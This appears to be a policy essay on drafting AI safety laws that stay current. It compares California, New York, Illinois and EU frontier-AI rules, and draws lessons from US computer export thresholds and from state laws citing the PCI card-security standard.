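The order moves the deadline for the first task up by eight months and the deadline for the second up by thirteen. It took effect the day Newsom signed it, which makes an executive order the fastest of California's instruments, but it directs state agencies, not companies. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the ban on unregistered people selling covered audits starts on January 1, 2029, and the governor can't move that date by order. Both new deadlines fall after Newsom leaves office, so his successor could relax them, but the agency would still have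 to meet the statutory deadlines.

### California's proposals of November 2026

On November 18, the California governor's office published the recommendations that the order had requested. They would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, replacing the pass marks that developers set for themselves. Independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified plans for shutting their models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its successors.

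Two months earlier, the legislature had enacted SB 813 without the minimum standards in the bill's draft. The proposals would also reach well beyond SB 53. The legislature warned in that law's opening findings against burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

Shutdown powers have had a similar history. SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. In July 2025 the Assembly committee proposed that SB 53 only require developers to disclose whether they could, and the enacted law doesn't require even that. CSIS, whose analysis runs to June 2026, concluded that the idea had lost support. Five months later the state's own experts recommended it. Support for a safeguard can change about as quickly as the models do, and the swap test doesn't predict those changes.

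A legal shutdown power should last well, because it doesn't depend on any particular model or technique. The company's shutdown plan would go out of date sooner, because it would need retesting when a model gains access to more systems or runs in more places. The power would do little about open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

How long baseline standards last will depend on who writes them. If the legislature put test scores in the statute, it would repeat the mistake of the invented clause about Intrusion Test 1.0. If it let an agency set and revise them, California would have the regulatory level that SB 53 lacks for most purposes. If independent testing became mandatory before May 2027, when the criteria for verification organizations are due, there would be no officially recognized testers to do it.

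Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The proposals are not binding until the legislature acts.

### New York's rule-writing office

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and the amendments she signed on March 27, 2026, brought the Act close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two laws require identical safety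 frameworks and transparency reports.

Unlike California, New York will have a new office within its Department of Financial Services implement its law. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the office can adopt rules and regulations "as needed". State procedure normally gives the public at least 60 days to comment on a proposed rule, so the office could probably settle a simple point within a few months.

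| Part | Where it stands | Who can revise it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions and core duties | Statute | Legislature | The March 2026 changes took about three months |
| Detailed rules for carrying out the Act | Regulation | Office in the Department of Financial Services | At least 60 days for comments, plus drafting |
| Approval of a federal reporting standard | Decision by the office | The office, which can revoke it | Case by case |
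| Tests, safeguards and pass mark | Developer's framework | Developer | At any time |

An agency with the power to implement a statute can usually fill in details but not change what the legislature has fixed. The office could probably specify what a useful summary of a risk assessment contains, but it probably couldn't lower the compute threshold or require a developer to reach a level of safety that the Act doesn't mention. New York can therefore revise the evidence requirements more easily than California can, but it has little more control over how safe a model must be.

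New York and California both let a developer follow an approved federal standard for incident reports. But New York, unlike California, also requires the developer to send the same reports to the state office at the same time, according to PolicyRisk's *S 8828*.

The amendment came three months after signing, but the governor and the legislature had agreed on it before the first text became law, and no company had yet had to follow that text. A correction that companies or legislators opposed would take longer. One of the March changes removed a clause on distilled models that might have aged badly. CSIS points out that developers might find other ways to make small models dangerous, which the clause would have missed.

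The office is part of a financial regulator, which is used to supervising a few large companies and asking them for confidential information. That experience is relevant, but the office may not start with staff who understand AI evaluations. Nobody can yet judge how it will use its powers.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. Its definitions, thresholds and structure closely follow those of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It mainly adds a requirement that developers hire an independent auditor. Earlier versions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act contained a similar requirement, but CSIS reports that it was removed from both before their final versions. For SB 53, the Assembly committee had proposed delaying the requirement until 2030 to give the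 small auditing industry time to grow.

| Part | Where it stands | Who can revise it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions and core duties | Statute | Legislature | By amending the Act |
| Duty to have an outside audit | Statute, from January 1, 2028 | Legislature | By amending the Act |
| How to carry out the audit | Requirements in the Act, judgment of the auditor | Legislature for the requirements, auditor for the rest | From one audit to the next |
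| Tests, safeguards and pass mark | Developer's framework | Developer | At any time |

Most of the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes a second wave of duties that includes the audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

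The duty to have an audit doesn't depend on the model generation, and a good auditor can update its methods for each audit. But the auditor assesses compliance, so a company that follows a weak framework can pass. California is preparing official criteria for verifiers but doesn't require anyone to use them, while Illinois requires companies to hire auditors a year after its law takes effect. The first mandatory audits for an auditor that meets California's criteria might well be in Illinois.

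### The EU's levels of law

The AI Act is officially an EU "regulation", but it counts as a statute here because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, passed it. Its four duties for models with systemic risk concern evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and security. CSIS points out that the Act states these duties broadly, without details on how to comply. Those details appear at several lower levels.

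| Part | Where it stands | Who can revise it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four duties | AI Act | Parliament and Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Just over eight months for the 2026 amendment |
| Compute threshold and other indicators | AI Act, with a power to change them | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Three months for objections, which either can extend by three more, after drafting |
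| Whether one particular model is covered | Commission decision | Commission | Case by case |
| Meaning of unclear terms | Commission guidelines, not binding | Commission | Whenever it publishes a new version |
| Ways to comply | Code of Practice, voluntary | The Commission's AI Office, with experts and companies | A review at least every two years |
| Tests, safeguards and pass mark | Developer's framework | Developer | At any time, with a review at least once a year |

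California's early draft nearly included the mechanism in the second row. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware make it necessary. The Commission does this through a "delegated act", a binding measure that takes effect if neither Parliament nor Council objects in time. This is probably the quickest way in any of the four laws to correct a threshold for everyone. So far the Commission hasn't changed the number that legislators chose in 2024, although the compute needed to reach a given ability has kept falling.

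The Commission may have felt less pressure to do so because it can also designate a single model below the threshold. This lets it cover one dangerous model without also covering dozens of harmless ones. It considers factors such as the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and how many users it has. The developer must wait six months to ask for a reassessment, and by then it may have released a successor.

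California leaves developers to decide when a modified model counts as a new one, while the EU addresses this in guidelines. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally counts as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. That threshold may become outdated, because a small amount of further training can change a model's behavior a great deal. The Commission can replace it without a vote in Parliament because it is set in guidelines.

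The Code of Practice provides most of the remaining detail. Developers don't have to sign it, but those that don't must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the four duties. The code's deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for harm to health, property or the environment. Developers following the code also need outside evaluation unless, according to CSIS, the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or they can't find suitable evaluators.

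The first exception suits minor updates but ought to lapse when a company releases a much more capable generation. The second could last for years if there are too few evaluators. Companies complained that even this softened requirement went beyond the Act. Their objection shows a limit on what drafters can leave to a voluntary code, which can't easily add a burden that the statute doesn't clearly contain.

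A review every two years is slow compared with the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, and the first review isn't due until mid-2027. This slow pace should matter less than it would for a list of tests, because signatories write and update their own frameworks within the code's general commitments.

The duties for these models began on August 2, 2025, and most leading Western developers signed the code that summer. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission gained the power to fine model developers a year later, so it has had that power for about four months. The first year showed that companies will accept a detailed code when it offers them a recognized way to comply. It is too early to say what the Commission will do when a developer follows a measure in the code that no longer works.

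### Missing standards and the high-risk delay

The AI Act also regulates high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring or in medical devices. These rules cover particular uses of AI, not frontier models as such, but they offer the best available test of a law that relies on technical standards. Legislators put broad requirements in the Act and left the specifications to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC.

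The Commission wanted the standards by the end of April 2025, about fifteen months before most high-risk duties were due to start. CEN and CENELEC missed that date and were still drafting most of the standards in November 2025. The Commission then proposed postponing the duties as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law.

| Type of high-risk system | Original start | New start | Delay |
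|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as hiring software | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |

The amendment entered into force six days before the first of the original dates. Companies that had taken that date seriously had already spent money preparing for it.

The Commission said missing standards were a major reason for the delay, and its first proposal would have tied the start of the duties to their availability. The duties for stand-alone systems would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other adequate support existed, and those for products twelve months after. The new dates in the table were originally the latest possible start dates. Parliament and Council dropped the condition and kept the dates, which gave companies more certainty. The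 duties will now start in December 2027 even if the standards are late again.

But the late standards don't fully explain the delay. Companies could legally have complied without them by working from the text of the Act, although this would have been expensive and uncertain, especially for small firms. The Act also allowed the Commission to write "common specifications" if standards were late, but it didn't. The Commission missed its deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and several governments were slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. Many companies wanted a delay anyway, and the Commission was trying to reduce the burden of EU law on business.

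By comparison, the Commission kept to the start date for the duties on general-purpose models. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause covering those duties as well as the high-risk ones. The model duties also depended on a lower-level text, the Code of Practice, which was also late. It was due on May 2 and appeared on July 10, just over three weeks before the duties began.

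One difference is that independent experts appointed by the AI Office wrote the code. They took comments from companies and others but didn't need the agreement that a standards committee seeks, and they finished in under a year. Their job was also easier, because they were writing for a handful of developers instead of every industry that uses high-risk AI. Two cases are too few to separate the effects of these differences from those of politics, but they suggest that a drafter who leaves detail to a lower level should consider whether the body responsible for it can finish the first version on time, as well as how quickly it can revise later ones.

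Putting the detail in the Act would have avoided the wait for standards, but it would have fixed that detail in 2024, when legislators knew no more about the right tests than the committees did. The staleness formula doesn't count this kind of delay, because it starts when a requirement takes effect. Sixteen months without a rule can harm the companies and people concerned as much as sixteen months with an outdated one.

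## Writing clauses that can be kept current

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems partly because they depended on standards that standards committees had not finished. A drafter can prepare for such delays by writing into each clause who may change it, what prompts a change, and what developers must do in the meantime. Legislatures have used such provisions in other fields for decades, and their experience shows how these provisions go wrong.

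### A result in statute, with methods left to an agency

A statute can state a required result and let an agency specify the methods. For example, it could read, "A developer shall prevent its models from giving the public serious help with biological weapons. The agency may specify by regulation how developers must demonstrate this." This approach suits cases where legislators can describe the harm but can't predict the technology.

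In 1985 the European Community decided to keep technical specifications out of its product safety laws. Until then it had been writing separate, highly technical laws for each product. In March that year a British minister told Parliament that progress was "disappointingly slow" (Hansard, *HC Deb 27 March 1985 vol 76 cc220-1W*, 1985). Two months later national governments approved *a new approach to technical harmonization and standards* (Council of the European Communities, 1985), under which laws would contain only essential safety requirements for wide categories of products, and standards bodies would write the specifications.

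The standards stayed voluntary, but authorities had to presume that a product made to an official standard met the requirements. A manufacturer could use another design if it proved that the product met the requirements and an independent body confirmed this. If a standard turned out to be inadequate, the Commission could have it withdrawn from the official list after consulting a committee, whereas changing an essential requirement took a new law.

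The resolution also said that the essential requirements should be precise enough for certifiers to apply before any standard existed. Companies found the AI Act's high-risk duties difficult to apply without standards. A drafter can check a clause for this problem by giving it to an experienced tester, without any regulations or standards, and asking whether the tester could use it to judge a real model.

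This approach also fails if the agency never uses its power, as happened with the EU's common specifications for high-risk AI. The wording "the agency shall specify, within 12 months" is therefore safer than "may specify". The statute should also impose a temporary duty, such as submitting a safety case, whenever no specification is in force.

### Schedules and the American limits on computer exports

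A schedule is a list or table attached to a law that an agency can amend without changing the main text. It suits compute thresholds, reporting deadlines and lists of dangerous abilities. But a schedule is little help if amending it takes too long, or if the agency may change a threshold's number but not its unit, both of which were problems with American limits on computer exports.

In the 1990s, exporters needed a license to sell fast computers to many countries because buyers could use them to design weapons. The government measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, records how the licensing limit rose. In the table, figures from 1996 onward apply to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, and dates from 1999 onward show when changes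 were announced.

| Date | License needed above |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. The last increase was just enough to allow exports of a popular server with 32 of the newest processors.

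In November 1997 Congress made part of the system slower. A new statute required exporters to notify the government before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to these countries. The president could raise that level, but an increase could not take effect until six months after a report to Congress. On February 1, 2000, the administration announced that an increase to 6,500 would now apply and that the next would be to 12,500. The second increase took effect on August 14, and 16 days later the administration announced a rise to 28,000. For most of the year, exporters worked with a level the government had already decided was too low.

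Congress had also required each report to explain the military uses of the newly permitted computers. Its audit office, the GAO, found the two reports from 2000 inadequate and still asked for a more thorough analysis in *Export Controls* (2002). So the waiting period delayed the changes without producing the scrutiny that might have justified the delay.

Raising the performance limit for computer exports couldn't fix a poor measure of performance. The GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the controls ineffective because people could link many uncontrolled computers into one powerful cluster. Clusters had reached 70,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. Government and industry experts told the GAO that MTOPS was an outdated and invalid basis for licensing.

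In January 2001 President Clinton said he supported ending the controls because they lacked a meaningful standard, but he kept them because the statute required them. In 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing that part of the statute. In December 2005 the group of countries that coordinates such controls approved a new measure of computing speed. McLoughlin and Fergusson thought the United States might still need Congress's approval to adopt it, because the old unit was in the statute. Although the speed threshold had changed at least seven times, the statute still used a unit designed for outdated technology.

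### The California Report on thresholds

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that policymakers have a way to update a threshold's value and to replace the metric altogether. Following this advice would have avoided much of the trouble described above. Governor Newsom requested the report in September 2024, and California received it in June 2025.

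They would start by choosing a metric that matches the aim of the law. A law meant to spare startups might use revenue, while one meant to prevent misuse might use tests of dangerous abilities. They then suggest checking how early a developer can know the figure, how easily anyone can measure it, and whether outsiders can verify it. Outside verification matters because a law may achieve little if each company alone decides whether it is covered, and they cite an earlier AI law in New York as an example.

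Training compute does fairly well on these checks, but Bommasani and colleagues advise against using it alone. They think that if lawmakers use it at all, it may work best as an easy first filter to find developers who deserve closer attention. They are also wary of measures of company size, such as the number of employees, because a small firm can build an influential model.

SB 53, which became law three months later, lets only the legislature change its thresholds. A drafter who wanted to follow the advice fully could write: "The agency may amend Schedule 1, including by replacing the unit of measurement, so that this Act continues to cover the developers of the most capable models." The final clause limits the agency's power and sets the direction in which it should correct an outdated threshold.

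### Referring to the current version of a standard

A private council writes the payment-card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, which normally binds shops through their contracts with banks. In 2007, Minnesota put part of one subsection into law in its own words. Nevada instead required compliance with the whole standard in 2009, according to InfoLawGroup's *Nevada Law Incorporates PCI and Provides a Liability Safe Harbor* (2009).

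The Minnesota Legislature's *325E.64 Access Devices; Breach of Security* prohibits businesses from keeping a card's security code, its PIN verification number or the full contents of its magnetic stripe once the bank has authorized a payment. For debit payments with a PIN, they can keep the data for up to 48 hours after authorization. The ban took effect in August 2007, and banks gained the right to recover their costs after a breach a year later, according to InfoLawGroup's *Minnesota's "Plastic Card Security Act"* (2007).

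Minnesota's wording has not changed since. It has aged fairly well because it names data that shops shouldn't keep, whatever equipment they use. But although the law defines the data in a card's chip, it bans keeping the full contents of only the magnetic stripe. The ban covers a security code wherever it is stored but leaves out the rest of the chip's data.

Nevada's clause, as published by FindLaw, requires businesses that accept payment cards to comply with the "current version" of the PCI Data Security Standard by the dates set in the standard or by its council. The standard was at version 1.2 when the clause was enacted. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Now is the time for organizations to adopt the future dated requirements* explains that version 4.0 added 64 requirements and delayed 51 of them until March 31, 2025. Those 51 requirements presumably became legal duties for Nevada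 businesses on that date without a vote in the legislature.

The law stayed current, but this burdened the businesses that had to follow it. InfoLawGroup's *Nevada's Security of Personal Information Law Post Four* (2009) called it a moving target. It was not entirely clear whether "current" meant the version of the standard in force when the law passed or at the time of a sale, though the reference to future deadlines suggested the latter. The standard had more than 200 requirements and made no allowance for small businesses. Its council, the card companies and the banks all interpreted it, and nobody had settled whose interpretation took precedence. A shop that followed its bank's mistaken advice could therefore break the law. Nevada protects compliant businesses from damages after a data breach, but a business might lose that protection over a trivial violation.

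Fixed text is reasonable for a short prohibition, but a reference is better for long technical requirements that change often. A clause can easily avoid some of Nevada's problems by defining "current" as the version in force when the developer acts, letting an agency reject or delay a new edition, and specifying whose interpretation prevails. Nevada's rule for its own government agencies is also less strict. According to FindLaw's *§ 603A.210. Security measures*, they must follow one private body's current security controls, or corresponding federal standards, "to the extent practicable".

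Who writes the standard matters a great deal in frontier AI. If a statute required developers to follow the current guidelines of the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the companies it would regulate, those companies could rewrite their own legal duties.

### Numbered versions and equivalent methods

An agency can avoid this dependence by publishing its own minimum standards in numbered versions. Each version should state when it takes effect, which models it covers and when it expires. A developer then knows which version applies to its next model, and an auditor can tell which version an old test report was supposed to satisfy. Announcing changes long before they apply, as the card council did, gives companies time to prepare.

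Old versions need an end date because they can otherwise pile up. If an agency issues a version every six months and accepts each one for a year after its replacement appears, three versions will soon be valid at once, and a developer can choose the easiest. The agency also has to decide whether models already on sale must meet the new version. Requiring this is usually reasonable for a screening test, which a developer can repeat, but makes less sense for a rule on training data, because the developer can't change how the old model was trained.

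If a law has to prescribe a method, it can add "or another method that the developer shows to be at least as effective" so that it doesn't forbid improvements. This wording works when there is a shared measure of effectiveness. If the measure is a test that every model now passes, a developer can't use it to show that its new method is better, and the agency has no good way to reject a worse one.

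Approvals can also take so long that the permission is of little use. The 1997 export law partly addressed this by letting an exporter notify the government of a sale. If none of the designated departments objected within ten days, the exporter needed no license on that ground. A frontier AI law could similarly let a developer switch methods 30 days after giving notice, unless the agency objects and gives its reasons. The agency can also approve a method once for everyone if many companies will use it. Nevada's card law does this for encryption by letting a state office add new technologies through regulation.

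### Review dates and expiry dates

A fixed review date makes someone look at a clause even if nobody has complained. How much this helps depends on the interval between reviews and on what happens afterwards. If a detail is equally likely to fail at any point between two reviews, it waits half the interval on average before anyone examines it:

average revision lag = review interval / 2 + time to revise

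If an agency reviews a regulation every two years and takes nine months to revise it, an outdated clause stays in force for an average of 21 months. Reviewing twice a year cuts this to 12 months. Even with constant review, the revision would still take nine months, so beyond a certain point an agency gains more from a faster procedure than from more frequent reviews.

Reviews fail when the reviewer can only recommend changes, as in California, or faces no consequence for missing the deadline. The statute can require the agency to decide whether to keep, change or repeal each detail, and to publish its decision and reasons. It can also require a review after certain events, such as within 30 days of the first perfect score on a test.

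Reporting rules especially need to be easy to update. Bommasani and colleagues suggest starting with a narrow definition of a reportable event, so that officials aren't flooded with reports, and then studying the reports for risks the definition misses. They say lawmakers could also authorize agencies to widen the definition.

An expiry date goes further, because the detail lapses unless someone renews it. This is useful when an outdated rule would do more harm than a temporary gap, for instance by blocking better methods. It is dangerous for a basic protection, which could disappear because the legislature is too busy to renew it or a small group of opponents blocks renewal. The drafter can reduce this danger by letting only the method expire. If a required test lapses, the developer still has a duty to test and must justify a test of its own until the agency names another.

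An expiry date also changes which side has to win a vote. In 2003, opponents of the computer export rules needed a majority to repeal them and fell short. If the rules had been due to expire, supporters would have needed a majority to renew them. Supporters had the votes in the House that year, so the rules might have survived anyway, but Congress would have had to decide whether to keep a measure that its own audit office considered invalid.

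### Repeating tests when a model is replaced

The last device keeps evidence current without any change to the law: "A developer shall repeat the tests before the first substantial use of a new model, and after any change to its weights, safeguards or tools that could affect the results." It suits anything measured on one particular model.

A developer can weaken such a duty by calling every release a minor update, so the clause will work better if it doesn't depend on the word "new". It can instead say that a test report lapses when the weights, screening software or tools it covers change in a way that could matter. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose audit findings that expire.

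A developer that releases five models a year and needs three weeks to run the full set of tests on each would spend 15 weeks a year testing, and a team under that much pressure may start to treat the tests as routine. The agency could allow a shorter set after small changes, provided the developer runs the full set if a result shifts by more than a stated amount.

Repeating a saturated test achieves nothing, so the clause also has to require tests that are still informative about the model in question.

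### Legal limits on who may revise

These devices move decisions away from the legislature, and constitutions limit how far that can go. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a legislative act give the Commission power to supplement or amend only the act's non-essential elements. The essential elements, which involve the main political choices, must stay in the act itself, and the act must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. The AI Act lets the Commission update the compute threshold in this way. A new duty to obtain a license before training a model would almost certainly be an essential element, even if it were placed in an annex.

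In the United States, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission et al. v. Consumers' Research et al.* (2025) confirmed that Congress does this by making clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power. The case concerned a fund that subsidizes telephone and other communications services. Congress had described the services as an "evolving level" that the commission would set periodically as technology advanced. The Court upheld the arrangement because the commission could pay only for essential, widely used and affordable services, and only for certain groups. A power to revise AI safety tests would have similar legal support if the statute named the harms, the factors to consider and the developers it covers.

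Courts seldom strike down a federal law for delegating too much power. The Supreme Court has rejected only two statutes for this reason, both in 1935, according to the Harvard Law Review's comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. But an agency can still lose in court if the statute is unclear. The legal blog Notice & Comment notes that judges no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law, and that they now expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. If Congress wants an agency to be able to replace a compute threshold with a test of ability, it should say so plainly in the statute.

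A private body may advise an agency but not govern in its place. In the same case, the Court allowed a private company to calculate figures for the fund because the commission could revise them and had the final decision. An AI standards body could similarly draft a test for an agency to approve.

Federal agencies also can't copy Nevada's wording in their regulations. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Incorporation by Reference* (2015), a regulation that refers to an outside publication covers only the approved edition. To adopt a later edition, the agency has to publish a notice and amend its regulation. FindLaw's *§ 1.51.1 Policy* shows the same rule in force in 2025. So a federal regulation that names a 2027 edition of a testing standard would still require that edition after experts had replaced it.

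Each state's constitution determines whether a law can automatically adopt future editions of a private body's standard. Nevada's clause has been in its statutes since 2009, but courts in some other states have rejected such laws. A drafter in one of those states can require an agency to approve each edition within, say, 60 days of publication.

### A redrafted clause

Suppose a bill contains this clause: "A developer shall screen all requests with ScreenGuard 2 and shall show that it blocks at least 95% of the attacks in Test Set A." The clause requires one classifier and sets one minimum score, but it doesn't mention the harm it is meant to prevent or let developers use a better product instead.

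The score also promises less than it seems to. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The drafter can divide the clause among the four levels of law, using illustrative numbers.

| Level | New text |
|---|---|
| Statute | "A developer shall prevent its frontier models from giving the public serious help with biological weapons. It shall test its protections before a model's first substantial use and after any change that could weaken them. The agency shall set the required level of protection, and the way to measure it, within 12 months, and may replace either. Whenever no level is in force, the developer shall submit a safety case." |
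| Regulation, version 1 | "In 500 hours of attempts by skilled testers, no single attack may obtain detailed answers to more than half of the agency's current questions. A developer may use any screening method. This version lapses after 24 months unless the agency renews it." |
| Technical standard | How to choose testers, count their hours, grade answers and set out the report |
| Guidance | "A classifier that examines the whole exchange is one suitable method. ScreenGuard 2 is an example." |

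Now suppose the developer replaces its model. The new one understands speech, which ScreenGuard 2 can't screen, and it knows much more biology.

| What must change | Who changes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier, followed by a new test | Developer | Before the model's first substantial use |
| The example in the guidance | Agency | Within about a month |
| The agency's questions, to include spoken ones | Agency | At once, without amending the regulation |
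| The instructions for grading spoken attacks | Standards committee | Perhaps two years |
| The pass mark, if answers to fewer questions are now dangerous | Agency | About nine months |
| The statute | Nobody | No change needed |

Under the original clause, the developer would have to keep using ScreenGuard 2 until the legislature removed the requirement, which would take 8 to 24 months by the earlier estimates. Under the new text, the developer can replace the classifier immediately. Until the committee has finished, the developer can also grade the spoken attacks by its own method and describe that method in its report.

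The pass mark remains a weak point because, for nine months, a developer could meet version 1 with a model that gives dangerous help on fewer than half the questions. Under the New Approach, national authorities could withdraw a dangerous product even if it came with proof of conformity. The AI statute could likewise treat meeting the pass mark as strong evidence of compliance that the agency can rebut. A developer that relied on the mark in good faith should have a chance to correct the problem before it faces a penalty.

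The regulation can limit how the questions change by stating which subjects they cover and how experts choose them. Limits are needed because switching to a much harder set would amount to making a new rule. The redrafted clause also depends on an agency with enough biologists and testers to keep it current. If the legislature doesn't fund one, developers will go on submitting safety cases that nobody is qualified to judge.

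### Signs that a clause has gone stale

Agencies and auditors can often see signs that a clause is failing before its next review. Each sign can have a harmless explanation, so the signs are worth checking before anyone rewrites the law.

| Sign | How to check |
|---|---|
| Every model passes | Test a model with its protections removed. If it passes too, the test no longer measures them. |
| The agency grants more waivers each year | Compare the reasons. If most applicants give the same one, the rule probably needs an exception or a new method. |
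| The agency misses a review | Find out whether it lacks staff, or has stopped using the clause. |
| Reports cite a withdrawn test or an old edition | See whether the law still requires it, and whether the replacement measures the same thing. |
| Ordinary products exceed a threshold meant for exceptional ones | Compare the products it now covers with the stated purpose of the law. |
| Developers run the required test but base their decisions on another | Ask what the second test reveals that the first doesn't. |

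The computer export rules showed several of these signs. By 2004 new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have needed a license for sale to China under the 1996 limit. In January 2002 a Commerce Department official told Congress that inspectors were behind on about 700 visits to check how foreign buyers were using American computers. Some of those visits were for machines no longer advanced enough to be controlled.

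An agency will notice signs that a rule is out of date sooner if it has to count them. A statute can require it to publish each year the share of models that pass each test, the number of waivers and the reasons for them, and any reviews it missed. If the agency has granted the same waiver to three developers, for example, the statute could require it to propose an amendment or explain why the rule should stay.
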